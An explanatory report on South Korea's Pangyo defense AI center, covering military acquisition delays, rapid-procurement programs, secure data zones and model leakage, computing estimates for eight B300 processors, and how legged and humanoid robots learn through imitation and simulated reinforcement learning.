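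Engineers rate a technology's maturity on a nine-point scale of technology readiness levels (TRLs). Exploratory development needs at least level 4, roughly a component that works in a laboratory. System development needs level 6, a prototype that works in realistic conditions (Seok, Park and Choi, 2025, *Policy Suggestion for Institutional Development of Rapid Demonstration Program*).

Much of the delay comes from doing these steps in sequence. Soldiers have had few chances to take part while companies develop the equipment they will use, so they may discover only at the end that it doesn't suit them, and by then the technology may also be out of date. Weapons projects were already becoming larger, more complex and slower in 2018, according to *Study on the Priority of Defense R&D Project* (Lee and Ahn, 2018).

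AI fits this process especially badly because the process ends with the delivery of a finished product and makes no obvious provision for updating it. Kim Min-seong of the software company MakinaRocks told a conference at the National Assembly in July 2026 that when tactics change, the military must quickly collect new data, retrain its models and redeploy them (covered in 류 (2026), *국방 AI 골든타임, 핵심은 ‘속도전’…"먼저 통합하는 쪽이 주도권*).

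The reviews do catch mistakes, though. The Ministry of National Defense's *2018 Defense White Paper* reported that officials had reviewed 35 requirements since November 2016 and found that 26 needed revision or carried risks. Changing a requirement on paper is much cheaper than changing a finished robot. The ministry also promised in the white paper to speed up acquisition, so Noh is addressing a problem it has known about for at least eight years.

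If the Army requested a new robot in late 2026 and followed the usual route, engineers would finish developing it between 2036 and 2041. That could easily be too late to prepare for the sharp fall in conscripts.

### How the Pangyo route works

The Pangyo route also begins when the Army states a need. The center's staff then bring together companies and university researchers with suitable skills. Soldiers join the team from the start and help run a proof of concept, a small trial to test whether a technique can work. If the Army decides from the results that it should field the equipment, it passes the project to a follow-up program such as rapid development.

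Suppose a bomb disposal unit wants a robot that can place a small charge beside an unexploded shell. The center might pair a company that makes four-legged robots with a university laboratory that works on robot arms. In the first week, a soldier might notice that the arm blocks the robot's camera when the operator most needs it. Under the usual process, the problem might go unnoticed until the final tests years later.

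The main change at Pangyo is that the team tries an idea before the Army decides whether it wants the equipment. Normally the military sets a requirement and then pays for development. Under the Pangyo approach, little money is lost if an idea fails after a few months, but a company whose idea succeeds still has no guaranteed buyer.

To find partners quickly, the center has a council called "AX 100+", with five divisions for different areas of physical AI. Noh plans to expand it so that he can form a team from companies the center already knows whenever the Army brings a new request. The name suggests he wants more than 100 members, most of whom would presumably be waiting for a suitable project at any given time.

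Noh also spoke of "three assigned tasks" when he signed the November agreement with the defense technology security association, 방 reported. The tasks are probably physical AI, AI that interprets images, and AI for explosive ordnance disposal, since the association's chairman named those three fields at the same event. The fields overlap a good deal, as a bomb disposal robot has to recognize a shell in its camera images and then move toward it without touching anything dangerous.

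The association's advice will probably be most useful when a project reaches field trials, because a startup with expertise in robots may know very little about how the Army runs a trial. But the association can't order equipment for the Army, so its advice won't determine who buys a successful robot.

The center wants soldiers to learn by working on projects as well as by taking courses. They would help develop and test the technology they are going to use, so that the military can later run and maintain it without relying entirely on the supplier. This should suit career soldiers better than conscripts, whose 18 months of Army service would end before a two-year project did.

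### Three months and two years

Noh told the December forum that the physical AI projects begun in 2026 had come close to a proof of concept about three months after the Army and researchers started discussing them. That is impressive, but it doesn't mean the center is far ahead of its two-year target, which is supposed to cover everything from a stated need to developed equipment.

The clearest foreign comparison is the Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), a US military office that finds commercial technology for the armed forces. The DIU typically takes one to two years to go from identifying a need to starting the move into production, according to *A Study on Establishing a Rapid Acquisition Process for the Military Application* (Jang, 2026). South Korea's Rapid Pilot Project, which funds prototypes for soldiers to try out, allows up to five years.

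| Process | Starts with | Ends with | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual Korean route | Stated need | Developed equipment | 10–15 years |
| Pangyo target | Stated need | Developed equipment | 18 months–2 years |
| Pangyo physical AI projects in 2026 | First discussions | Nearly a PoC | About 3 months |
| Rapid Pilot Project | Work on a prototype | Possible purchase | Up to 5 years |
| US DIU | Identified need | Move to production | 1–2 years |

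Noh said the 10 to 15 years ran "from requirement to development", and his two-year target seems to cover the same span. The whole process could therefore take longer than two years, since the robots must also be manufactured and units trained to use them.

The projects must also have begun before the center opened, because three months before the forum was early September, more than a month before the opening ceremony. The early speed was therefore partly due to arrangements that Ajou University and the Army had already made. 김 reports no test results from the projects, so the figure is evidence of how fast the teams worked but little evidence of how well their robots perform.

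### Korea's earlier attempts to buy faster

The government's arms procurement agency, the Defense Acquisition Program Administration (DAPA), has been trying to speed up the process since 2008, when it began a program to field mature Korean technology within three years. Seok and colleagues write that few projects led to equipment in service and that critics said the program had wasted tens of billions of won.

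In 2020, DAPA tried again by buying civilian products that used new technology, aiming to get them within six months, and giving them to soldiers to try. It modeled this on an American program for fielding equipment within five years, according to Eom and Lee's *Improvement of Evaluation Index for Rapid Acquisition Project Selection* (2022). In *A Study on the Development of a Rapid Demonstration Acquisition Project* (2022), Jeon, who worked in the Army's test and evaluation group, and Lee judged that the Korean version still needed many changes before it could become an established way to buy weapons.

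Bae (2023) found in *An Analysis of Operational Efficiency for the Rapid Demonstration Acquisition Project* that some of the products were fielded, but that people still disagreed about whether DAPA was running the program well. Few products could meet the six-month deadline, and members of parliament complained that too few trials led to formal requirements. DAPA stopped these purchases, and since 2024 it has funded only research and development under what is now the Rapid Pilot Project.

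A company in this program has about two years to build a prototype. The military then has two to three years to try it, declare an urgent requirement and perhaps buy some. The program had about 58 billion won (roughly $40 million) in 2024, and a project typically costs tens of billions of won, so it can fund only a handful at a time. The first projects began in 2022 and were starting to finish in 2025, so they took about three years, already longer than the Pangyo target, before any large order.

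A second program, Rapid Requirements, should give companies more certainty because the military approves an urgent requirement at the start. It began in 2023, but by April 2026 Jang could find no confirmed case of anyone using it.

The legal basis for the pilots is Article 17-2 of the Defense Acquisition Program Act. A May 2023 amendment lets the heads of the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps run their own pilots, alongside a research institute attached to ADD. The Army planned to begin its first in 2025, and the Navy and Air Force in 2026. The institute chooses from ideas that companies and universities propose, while the services start from their own needs. A project from Pangyo would fit more naturally into an Army pilot, since the Army asked for it.

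The choice matters to a small company because the payment rules differ. The institute gives research grants and can pay before the work is complete. The Army has to use an ordinary government contract, under which a company can in principle claim payment only after completing the work. An Army contract, unlike a grant, can include a profit, but a startup might run out of money before it is paid.

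Jang also surveyed 58 people in the summer of 2025, 42 from industry and 16 experts. About 70 percent thought the usual process responded poorly to new commercial technology, and 94 percent wanted reform. The most common complaint about the Rapid Pilot Project was that a successful prototype didn't lead to a guaranteed production order. The sample is small. Companies have an interest in guaranteed orders, but the experts wanted reform even more strongly than the companies did, so self-interest is unlikely to explain all of the support for reform.

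### Where a project can still stall

A successful proof of concept (PoC) may not be mature enough for the next program, the Rapid Pilot Project. A PoC corresponds to about technology readiness level (TRL) 3, while Seok and colleagues infer that the project expects at least TRL 6. Someone would have to fund the work of turning the first trial into a sturdy prototype that works in realistic conditions. Seok and colleagues suggest that the services could take on less mature technology and leave the more mature projects to the institute. That would help Pangyo, but it would require changing the rules.

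Cho Kyu-tae, who heads the AI laboratory at LIG D&A, told the July conference that many problems with AI systems are hard to find until people run them, 류 reported. He wanted government support for field trials because of their high cost. Since 2024, the law has allowed a simpler performance test to replace the formal military evaluation for equipment from the Rapid Pilot Project.

Teams can also overlook basic military conditions at the start. *A Study on the Development of Evaluation index for Rapid Acquisition Project*, from Ajou University, which now runs the Pangyo center, reports that the criteria for choosing rapid projects give little opportunity to check which radio frequencies a device needs or what environment it must withstand. A robot that works over office Wi-Fi might need a new radio before the Army could use it in the field.

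Safety approval could take longer for robots than for most software. The Army will presumably want strong evidence that a robot won't drop a shell or walk into a soldier, and three months of trials can't reveal many rare failures. Engineers also have to review the quality of a rapidly developed design. Doing every check required for an ordinary weapon may use up the time the program was meant to save, but engineers may miss a fault if they rush.

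Waiting for funding alone could take up more than half of the two-year target. Parliament has already settled the defense budget for 2027. If a Pangyo team finishes its PoC in December 2026 and the next stage needs a new budget item, the money won't arrive until January 2028, 13 months later. The Army could avoid the wait by using money already set aside, such as the funds for the 2027 trials of physical AI.

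Production is the biggest uncertainty. After a successful pilot, the law allows the military to buy a minimum operational quantity directly from the developer without a new competition. A unit could then use a few robots in actual operations. Larger orders may have to go back through the usual requirement, planning and feasibility stages, so the Army could wait years for another hundred robots after getting its first ten fairly quickly.

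Jang proposes a new route modeled on the DIU. The military would publish a problem within 30 days, sign contracts within 90 days and allow up to two years for prototypes and field trials. The unit that asked for the equipment would receive the first batch, and wider use would follow within two to five years. Even under this plan, two years is about enough for a tested prototype, so Noh's target would be hard to meet if it included large-scale production. DAPA is working on a law to create a faster route for commercial technology.

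### Seongnam's defense companies

A small robotics company would often need a larger partner to manufacture and maintain its robots for the Army. Seongnam's mayor, Shin Sang-jin, wants to link local AI and software companies with big arms manufacturers such as LIG D&A and Hanwha Aerospace. The city's business agency plans to advise companies on defense rules, help them find partners for development and trials, and then help them sell technology that has worked.

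LIG D&A's planned research campus is the largest part of this effort. It could put experienced weapons engineers close to the startups at Pangyo. But if construction starts in 2028 as planned and takes two years, the campus will open just as the hubs' current funding ends. The company and the city agreed on the campus separately from the center's program, so it won't help with the current projects.

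A bigger partner could create a different problem if the Army came to depend on it. Kim Pil-su, an executive at Naver Cloud, told the December forum that the military needs a common platform so that another company can take over if a supplier can't continue. His company would like to supply such platforms, but the concern is reasonable, especially when so many potential suppliers are startups.

### AX Sprint and other shortcuts

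The ministry's AX Sprint program avoids some of these problems by starting with AI that already works in civilian life. The ministry has chosen 20 projects and will spend 40 billion won on them through 2027, Edaily's Kim reported. Each project will get an average of 2 billion won, about as much as each hub probably had for research in 2026. The total is well below what the government originally proposed for 2026 alone.

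The best-known project is a secure military smartphone from a group led by Samsung SDS. Soldiers now need different controllers for different makes of drone, and the phone would let them fly several makes from one device. It would also translate conversations during joint operations with American troops. Samsung SDS and Samsung Electronics are adapting a similar phone that they have supplied to the US Army since 2018.

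Other Sprint projects would turn drone footage into three-dimensional maps, forecast the weather for operations or predict how long equipment will last. The ministry wants to test the products in real units and then extend them to all the armed forces. Most of the products are mainly software, which is much easier to distribute than walking robots because each robot has to be manufactured.

Sprint is therefore the better choice when a suitable product exists and mostly needs adapting. Pangyo is more useful when the Army has a problem that no company has solved, such as building a legged robot that can handle unexploded shells. Pangyo's projects will probably fail more often, and a fair comparison of the two programs would have to allow for that.

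Companies with finished products have another option. On 12 November 2026 the government named its first six "defense innovation products", including a drone station and a combat uniform that doesn't melt in fire. 김 (2026) reports in the Newspim article *드론스테이션·불 안 녹는 전투복…국방 혁신제품 6개 첫 지정* that the label should help small companies make their first sales to the state and bring civilian technology into the military faster.

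The Army can also improve equipment it already owns through a program, begun in 2021, that pays for small upgrades without a new requirement decision by the Joint Chiefs (Kang, Shim and colleagues, *A Study on the Efficiency Analysis of the Maximization of Performance*, 2024). If Pangyo's researchers developed better image recognition for a bomb disposal robot already in service, this program might be the quickest way to get it to soldiers. A new humanoid would almost certainly have to go through a longer process.

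## Military data, secure access and computing power

South Korea's military holds plenty of data that could help train robots, but security rules make it hard for companies and universities to use, Noh told the December forum. The data also doesn't follow standard formats, Kim reported. To give civilian researchers access, the Pangyo center has a secure zone where they can train AI on military data without taking the data out. At present they can't take the trained AI out either, which is a problem because the center wants to put it in robots.

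### Why companies rarely get the data

Much of the most useful data is secret. Since 2023 the defense ministry has had a platform where the armed forces can develop AI models, but it accepts only unclassified data, mostly about supplies, personnel and finance. Most data from weapons and command systems is secret, and the platform doesn't meet the security standards for it, according to *국방 AI, 군사비밀 데이터까지 활용* (이나연, 2026).

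Unclassified data is hard to reach too, because the military keeps its internal networks separate from the internet. As 배 (2024) explains in *지능화 전장을 대비한 국방 데이터 관리 발전방향*, anyone who analyzes internal data has to do it on a military network, with the software and computers already there. A startup can't log in from its own office, and the Army can't send the data to a commercial cloud for processing. 배, who works at Korea National Defense University, considers this the biggest obstacle that security policy creates for military AI.

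The military's networks are also separate from one another. 강 reported that the general defense network, the battlefield network and the weapons research network each have their own data centers and AI equipment. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Joint Chiefs all use different command systems. When the ministry's platform was new, staff had to move some data onto it manually on portable drives.

Separation makes it harder for an intruder to move from one network to another. But 배 points out that someone who breaks into a network can read everything on it. He prefers the American "zero trust" approach, in which the system checks a user's permission each time they try to open new data, even if they are already inside the network.

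### Data that AI can't learn from

Even a company with full permission might find the data useless, because the services have no common way of organizing it and units usually build each dataset for a single analysis. The Army's combat training center, for example, had recorded its exercises as long series of unlabeled numbers. Nobody could tell what each number meant, so a model couldn't learn from them. By 2024 the military was converting these records into a usable form.

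Some data barely exists. In 2021 and 2022 the Navy tried to build a set of images for identifying ships, but it had too few photographs of North Korean vessels. The project team made 3D substitutes, but these were inaccurate, and labeling everything by hand was slow and led to mistakes. The project never got as far as training a model. A plan to predict demand for spare parts also lacked data, because there were too few recorded breakdowns.

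Medical imaging went better. Military hospitals had a large stock of X-rays, and AI trained on them learned to detect lung disease and common fractures. Bomb disposal is probably more like the ships, since a robot must recognize rare shells that may be rusty, broken or half buried. The Army may have to photograph many of these shells specially to train it.

Artificial data can hide a shortage of real data for a while. 배 describes weapon systems that passed their official tests on artificial data, then performed poorly on the military's real data. A Pangyo team short of real images could easily make the same mistake.

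### How the secure zone works

김 describes a simple process:

1. A company or university team asks for the data it needs.
2. The military processes the data and loads it onto a server.
3. The team trains its model on the data inside the secure zone.
4. The team tests the model there.
5. The finished model stays in the zone.

Suppose a team building a bomb disposal robot asks for images of unexploded shells. The Army might remove the dates and locations, convert the images to one format and label each type of shell. The researchers could then train a model to recognize the shells and test it on images held back from training.

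Preparing the data could easily take longer than training the model. A service creating a new dataset normally has to write a data protection plan and send it to the military's counterintelligence command for review. The command also inspects the security arrangements before the dataset is complete. If every request at Pangyo had to go through these checks, they would take up much of the center's two-year target. Reusing datasets that have already passed would save time.

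The zone probably holds little secret data so far, since even the ministry's platform can't yet handle it. The ministry is spending 21.4 billion won (about $15 million) to upgrade the platform by the end of 2027. Users of secret data will need a password and a security device, and the system will record every time someone views, changes or copies a file. The upgrade will also add a searchable catalog of data from all the services, according to *군사비밀 데이터도 AI 학습에 활용…국방 AI 플랫폼 고도화 착수* (강, 2026). The National Information Society Agency (NIA), a state technology body that runs the tender and manages the project for the ministry, set a bid deadline of 19 August 2026. The work should take 15 months, so to finish in 2027 NIA had to sign a contract by the end of September, about six weeks after bids closed.

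The defense AI data center would go further by connecting the hubs to secure zones for restricted and secret data. But the ministry is still planning it, so Pangyo's researchers will not have it for some time.

Civilian agencies already use a similar system. South Korea had 14 "data safe zones" at 11 institutions in early 2026, Digital Today (2026) reported. Researchers there work with data that isn't open to the public, and only the results of their analysis may leave, according to the science ministry's notice *2026년 데이터안심구역 지정 신청 공고* (과학기술정보통신부, 2026). That wording may allow researchers to take out a trained model, which Pangyo's current rule doesn't permit.

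### How a model can reveal its training data

Noh said the ban on removing models exists because security comes first for now. A trained model can reveal some of its training data, which is one good reason for the ban.

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers, called parameters, until its answers fit the examples well. Ideally the model learns general patterns, such as the usual shape of a mortar shell, but it can also memorize individual examples, especially unusual or often repeated ones. A language model may then complete a passage from its training text word for word when someone types the beginning.

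Image models can leak training data in less obvious ways. They are often more confident about pictures they were trained on than about new ones, so someone with a copy of the model can test a photograph and guess whether the military had used it. An attacker can sometimes also reconstruct a rough training image by gradually changing a random picture until the model confidently labels it as a particular shell. These attacks take many attempts, which nobody can limit or monitor once the attacker has a copy.

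A bomb disposal robot's trained model may be a more valuable secret than the photographs used to train it. An enemy with a copy of the model could find out which shells the robot fails to recognize, then test disguises for a mine until one worked.

Developers can reduce leaks by deleting duplicate examples or by adding random noise during training to limit the effect of any single example. The noise usually makes the model somewhat less accurate. Developers can also test for leaks by attacking their own model before releasing it, but they will find only the kinds of leak they think to look for.

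### Getting the model onto a robot

A robot in the field needs to run its model on board. If it sent camera images to a server at Pangyo and waited for instructions, the center would have to connect the secure zone to the outside world, and a slow or jammed radio link could leave the robot idle beside a live shell.

Researchers may be able to run a model on a robot inside the zone, which might be enough for a simple proof of concept, but field trials are harder. The Army may be able to move a model to its own bases, since the reported ban is on taking models outside and a military network might not count as outside. Models trained in the zone will eventually need some such route to enter service.

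Companies can also keep most of a robot's software out of the zone. Walking, balancing and climbing over rubble don't depend on military secrets, so a company can train a model for these skills in its own laboratory. The company would then bring a copy of the model into the zone and add only the skills that need military data, such as recognizing particular shells. It would keep the original model but couldn't sell the improved one to civilian customers.

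The center is discussing how to widen the permitted uses step by step, Noh said, though 김 gives no dates. In 2024 배 proposed three stages for the whole military:

- Civilians would first use military data from a restricted room, on a terminal with a security module.
- Later they could connect from anywhere through a virtual private network (VPN), an encrypted link.
- Eventually the military would put its data on commercial networks and use commercial computers to analyze it, with zero-trust checks.

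Pangyo is roughly at the first stage. The later stages would make data easier to reach but wouldn't by themselves settle when a model may leave. A sensible start would be to release models trained on the least sensitive data, after testing them for leaks. A supply robot's model mostly needs data on terrain and obstacles, so it should be easier to approve than one for bomb disposal.

The government plans to let promising small companies use military data and test sites to demonstrate their technology, according to Financial News' *Government to actively foster new national security innovation companies* (2026). The Army will have to accept some risk in any case, because an enemy could capture a robot with an AI model on board. Encryption would make the model harder to copy, but probably not impossible.

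### What eight B300 processors can do

The center has eight Nvidia B300 processors for its robots. Hannam University's group supplies them under the hubs' shared infrastructure project, and the center plans to get more in 2027. The ministry is funding 16 processors of at least the same class for its upgraded platform, which will support AI development across all the armed forces.

Nvidia's own system with eight of these processors, the DGX B300, is a good guide to what Pangyo's system can do. It has 2.1 terabytes of processor memory, or about 260 gigabytes per processor. *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (Tom's Hardware, 2025) gives a slightly higher figure of 288 gigabytes per processor.

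The processors' speed depends on how precisely they calculate. With very rough 4-bit numbers, the eight processors reach 108 petaflops, or 108 million billion calculations per second. They reach 144 petaflops with "sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the calculations. With 8-bit numbers, Nvidia lists 72 petaflops, also with sparsity.

Robot developers commonly train with more precise 16-bit numbers and without sparsity. Leaving out sparsity halves the 8-bit speed to 36 petaflops. Judging by OpenZeka's *NVIDIA DGX GB300*, which covers a larger system with the same generation of processors, using 16-bit numbers halves it again, to about 18 petaflops for all eight processors, or 2.25 each.

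### How long training would take

Nvidia's GR00T N1, an open model for humanoid robots from March 2025, has 2.2 billion parameters and produces movements from camera images and a written instruction. Nvidia's paper on the model reports that pretraining, the main training run, took about 50,000 hours of processor time on H100s, an older type of processor. A thousand H100s would need about 50 hours to do the same work.

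An H100 runs at about 1 petaflop with 16-bit numbers, so a B300 is roughly 2.3 times as fast. The B300 also moves data to and from memory about 2.3 times as fast. Eight B300s are therefore equivalent to about 18.4 H100s, and pretraining on them would take 50,000 ÷ 18.4 = 2,717 hours, or 113 days.

Fine-tuning, which adapts a trained model to a new task, needs far less computing than pretraining. Nvidia pretrained GR00T N1 in 200,000 steps of 16,384 examples each, or about 3.3 billion examples including repeats. Its fine-tuning runs took 20,000 to 60,000 steps of either 128 or 1,024 examples each. The smallest run would use 2.6 million examples and the largest 61 million. The times below assume that each example takes as much computing as it did in pretraining.

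| Training job | Examples | H100 hours | Time on eight B300s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3.3 billion | 50,000 | 113 days |
| Largest fine-tuning run | 61 million | 940 | 2 days |
| Smallest fine-tuning run | 2.6 million | 39 | 2 hours |

These estimates assume that all eight processors work on one job without interruption and that the software uses them as efficiently as Nvidia used its H100s. If a B300 were only 1.5 times as fast as an H100 in practice, pretraining would take 174 days. The estimates also leave out failed runs and the considerable computing that Nvidia used to generate artificial training videos.

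If the center split its processors equally among its three assigned tasks, pretraining a model like GR00T N1 would take most of a year. It makes much more sense to bring an existing model into the secure zone and fine-tune it there, and eight processors are plenty for that. A team could try a new version every few days, so computing power will probably slow the early projects less than getting good data will.

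Memory shouldn't be a problem either. Training a model this size takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 35 gigabytes, for the model and the values the training software tracks, plus space for the examples. That fits easily on one B300. The finished model takes up about 4.4 gigabytes at 16-bit precision, small enough for a computer inside a robot.

More processors in 2027 would mainly let more teams work at once. They would also help if researchers wanted to train larger models or generate their own artificial data.

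### One platform or several suppliers

At the December forum, Kim Pil-su of Naver Cloud said South Korea needs control over all its defense technology, not just its own AI models. He wants the services to have a common platform and to connect their data and terms through an ontology, a formal description of the things an organization deals with, what people call them and how they relate.

For instance, an Army bomb disposal team might record an "unexploded shell" while an Air Force team clearing a runway records a "dud". An ontology could state that both are explosive hazards, that each has a type and a location, and that only a qualified team may move them. Software could then search both sets of records at once. The Pangyo researchers would have more examples for training models and wouldn't need to learn each service's vocabulary first.

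Others besides Kim are asking for this. Speakers at an August 2026 seminar proposed building defense AI as a "full stack" that links computers, data, an ontology and command systems, 이나연 reported. They also wanted changes to how the military requests and budgets for AI.

Shin (2026) reports in *‘Defense AX’ Combines Closed Networks and Security* that Naver Cloud, which sells such systems, set up a defense AX (AI transformation) unit on 1 June 2026 and presented its plans at a seminar in Daejeon on 10 June. The company proposes to bring the armed services' data together in a central data center, with smaller centers for frontline units, ships and mobile command posts that would keep working if communications failed. It would combine its AI models with an ontology of military doctrine, weapons and terms, and send engineers to work at military sites. ZDNet Korea reported that the company and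 Korea University began work on the Joint Chiefs' AX hub in July.

There is a good case for using several suppliers instead. They would have to compete on price, and a fault or bankruptcy at one wouldn't stop all the work. The US military buys its shared cloud from Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle through a $9 billion program. Companies also have different strengths. NC AI, a rival of Naver, focuses on robots and is working with the manufacturer Hyundai Rotem on a simulator for ADD (Lee, 2026, *AI model rivalry expands into defense sector*). Its products may be more useful to Pangyo than a system designed mainly to advise commanders.

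The military already buys from several companies. NHN supplies it with an office collaboration tool and planned to extend the service to 300,000 personnel in late 2026. KT belongs to the group building the hubs' shared platform. If the ministry also bought Naver's platform, it would need to connect the two platforms or move data from one to the other.

Using several suppliers creates extra work, because each new system needs its own security review and has to be integrated with the rest. A shared ontology would reduce this work without requiring everyone to buy from the same company. The ministry could own the data definitions and publish the technical rules for connecting to its systems, then let companies compete to supply the parts. This would also address Kim's concern about replacing a supplier that fails, since Naver would be much harder to replace if it owned the definitions.

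### A shared data center for defense companies

Pangyo's secure zone is for research with the Army's data. Defense companies also have sensitive data, such as weapon designs and factory records, which they can't easily put on an ordinary cloud. On 17 September 2026, politicians, companies and universities launched a council at the National Assembly Library to plan a shared AI data center for the industry (김, 2026, *민관학, 방산 전용 AI 데이터센터 구축 추진…GPU·보안 공동 활용*).

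The main argument for sharing is cost. Ryu Yeon-seung, the Myongji University professor who chairs the council, said small and medium-sized companies would have to spend enormous sums on processors and security to build their own systems. An executive at Firstec, a defense company, said the company was trying to automate production and train staff in AI but lacked the money and people to achieve visible results alone. The center would have to comply with separate laws on military secrets and defense technology, so the council plans to draw up security standards and a model design.

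Park Sun-won, a lawmaker from the ruling Democratic Party, wants the state to build the center first, then charge companies to use it and also open it to researchers and government bodies. A project in the southeastern city of Changwon is further along. In July 2026 the city and South Gyeongsang Province signed an investment agreement with three companies for a 100-megawatt data center for the defense industry. It is expected to cost 1.66 trillion won (more than $1.1 billion), about 60 times what Hannam's group will receive for all five hubs.

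A center that size could power thousands of servers like the one at Pangyo, so it may be hard to fill if its customers are mostly small manufacturers. A successful attack could also expose many companies' designs at once, but a small company would probably struggle to protect its own server as well as a specialist center could.

Construction is due to start in July 2027. Part of the center is scheduled to operate in the first half of 2030, and the rest is due to be complete in 2031. Pangyo's startups will therefore need other computers for most of the hub's current funding period. Even after the center opens, the Army would have to approve any transfer of its data from Pangyo to Changwon.

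## How humanoid and legged robots learn their tasks

The Pangyo center plans to build virtual battlefields and to train and test humanoid and multilegged robots, 방 reported. Jhoo adds that it will collect data from physical machines in operation. The center has not disclosed a learning method, simulator or robot model, and it has published no success rates.

The center's plans suggest two ways its robots could learn. It could use virtual battlefields for reinforcement learning, in which a simulated robot improves by trial and error, and recordings from real machines for imitation learning, in which a robot copies a person. Many robotics laboratories combine the two methods, and the center probably will as well.

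Both methods produce a robot policy, the learned function that turns what a robot senses into its next movement. The policy is usually a neural network, a calculation with many parameters that training adjusts. A legged robot typically runs its policy about 50 times a second, so each output controls the robot for about 20 milliseconds.

### Copying a person

The most direct way to train a policy is to record a person controlling the robot to do the job, which engineers call teleoperation. An operator might steer a robot arm with a handheld controller, or wear a headset and gloves while a humanoid copies their arm movements. Software has to adapt the movements because the robot's limbs have different proportions from a person's. A computer saves the robot's sensor readings together with the operator's chosen movement many times a second.

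Training then makes the policy's movements as close as possible to the operator's. It does this by reducing a loss function, a number that measures how wrong the policy is. A simple version is:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖π(oᵢ; θ) − aᵢ‖²

Here oᵢ is the sensor readings at recorded moment i, aᵢ is the operator's movement at that moment, and N is the number of moments. Given the same readings, the policy π, with parameters θ, would have made the movement π(oᵢ; θ). If the operator turned a joint by 0.5 radians and the policy would have turned it by 0.3, that moment adds 0.04 to the sum. An error half as large adds 0.01, so training focuses mainly on reducing large errors.

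This formula can fail when operators handle the same situation differently. If half the operators steered left around a rock and half steered right, the movement with the smallest average error goes straight into the rock. Newer methods learn a range of likely movements and pick one.

Drift is harder to fix. A small mistake takes the robot off the operators' path and into situations where the policy has fewer examples to copy. It then makes a larger mistake and drifts further. Operators can record recoveries from mistakes as well as clean runs, or correct the robot while the policy is running and add those corrections to the training data.

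Collecting demonstrations takes a lot of human time. If each demonstration takes a minute and resetting the scene takes half a minute, 1,000 demonstrations take 25 hours. For bomb disposal, the operators should also be specialists, whom the Army presumably needs for actual disposal work.

Nobody can easily control a dozen leg joints by hand, so researchers usually teach robots to walk by having them copy an existing walking program or, for humanoids, a person's recorded motion. *Learning Quadruped Walking from Seconds of Demonstration* (2026) trained policies for the Unitree Go2, a commercial robot about the size of a dog, on at most ten seconds of walking per task. The walking was recorded on a flat indoor floor, but the robot was also tested on bricks and grass. The paper's improved method coped with a wider range of rough ground than plain imitation, which deteriorated quickly once the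 terrain differed from the floor in the recordings. Plain imitation would therefore be a poor choice for rubble unless the demonstrations included rubble.

### Trial and error in simulation

Reinforcement learning can work without demonstrations. The robot tries movements, a program scores the results, and training makes higher-scoring movements more likely. An untrained robot may fall thousands of times, so engineers usually start in a simulator, software that calculates the forces between the robot's body and the ground.

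The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward:

J(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁) ]

R is the reward for one step. It depends on the robot's situation sₜ, its movement aₜ and the situation that follows. E means the average over many runs, which start in different positions and include random events. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99 and 50 steps a second, a reward one second away counts for about 61 percent of its value.

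For walking, much of the reward comes from moving at the speed the operator requests. A common formula is exp(−e²/σ), where e is the difference between the actual and requested speeds and σ sets how strict the scoring is. With σ at 0.25, a perfect match scores 1, an error of 0.1 meters per second scores 0.96, and an error of 0.5 scores 0.37.

Engineers have to write the reward carefully, because training reinforces any shortcut that scores well. If they reward only speed, the robot may learn to throw itself forward, so they subtract points for things like falls and jerky movements. A popular training algorithm, proximal policy optimization, reinforces movements that turned out better than expected but limits how much the policy can change after each batch of attempts. Without that limit, one lucky batch could ruin a gait that already worked.

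### From simulated rubble to a real robot

Suppose the Army wants a four-legged robot to carry a chemical sensor across the rubble of a collapsed building. In *Toward Reliable Sim-to-Real Predictability for MoE-based Robust Quadrupedal Locomotion*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) carried out most of the necessary steps with a Go2, but without the sensor.

The researchers first built simulated terrain with slopes of up to about 30 degrees, stairs up to 25.7 centimeters high, and blocks between 5 and 27.5 centimeters high. The robots started on easy versions and moved to harder ones as they improved. Blocks and rough slopes are a reasonable first approximation of rubble, but real rubble also shifts underfoot, so an engineer would want to add slabs that tilt or slide.

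Next, the team varied the simulated robot and its surroundings at random, a technique called domain randomization. No simulator matches a real robot exactly, so the policy has to work across a range of possible robots. The main ranges, with the reason each would matter for the sensor job, were:

| Property | Range in training | Relevance to the sensor job |
|---|---|---|
| Friction coefficient | 0.5 to 1.5 | Dusty tile is slipperier than concrete |
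| Change in load | −1 to +1 kg | The sensor adds weight |
| Body's center of mass | Up to 3 cm each way along three axes | The sensor may sit off-center |
| Motor strength | 80 to 120 percent of normal | Motors vary and can weaken as they heat up |
| Control delay | 0 to 20 milliseconds | Sensors and computers take time to respond |

A 700-gram sensor falls within the load range. A 3-kilogram one doesn't, so the team would have to widen the range and train again.

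The policy receives 45 numbers: the body's tilt and rate of rotation, the position and speed of all 12 joints, the requested speed and direction, and its own previous movement. It uses the latest five sets of these numbers, covering about a tenth of a second. Wu and colleagues left out cameras and lidar, which measures distance with a laser, because both often fail in dense smoke, poor light or violent shaking.

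To make up for this, they trained two networks together. The "teacher" received extra information available only in simulation, such as the exact height of the ground around the robot. The "student" had only the readings available on a real Go2 and learned to infer the teacher's extra information from them. For example, if a foot stops earlier than expected, it has probably hit a block. The student contains several smaller networks, or "experts", and weights them according to the terrain and the command.

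The policy's output is a target angle for each joint. A simple controller then calculates how hard the motor should turn:

torque = 20 × (target angle − actual angle) − 0.5 × joint speed

If a stationary joint is 0.2 radians short of its target, the motor applies 4 newton-meters. The second term slows the joint to keep the leg from overshooting.

The team trained 8,192 simulated robots at once, so each second of simulated time produced about 2.3 hours of walking experience. When they found unwanted behavior, they adjusted the reward, for example by adding a term to stop the thighs splaying outward at high speed.

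A high training score can be misleading because a policy may depend on quirks of the simulator. Wu and colleagues therefore tested their policies in a second simulator with different software, on seven types of terrain at up to ten levels of difficulty. They checked this approach with a policy that had scored well in training but performed much worse on the real robot. The second simulator's predictions of how accurately the robot would follow speed commands had about 37 percent less error than the training simulator's. Testing in a second simulator costs little compared with repairing a broken robot, and the Pangyo center would benefit from adopting this method.

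In real-world trials, the team compared its policy with the Go2's built-in controller and three earlier research methods (CTS, HIM and DreamWaQ). In one test the robot had to climb a 30-centimeter obstacle, and in another it had to stay upright after a sudden sideways pull of 80 to 100 newtons, roughly the weight of an 8 to 10 kilogram object.

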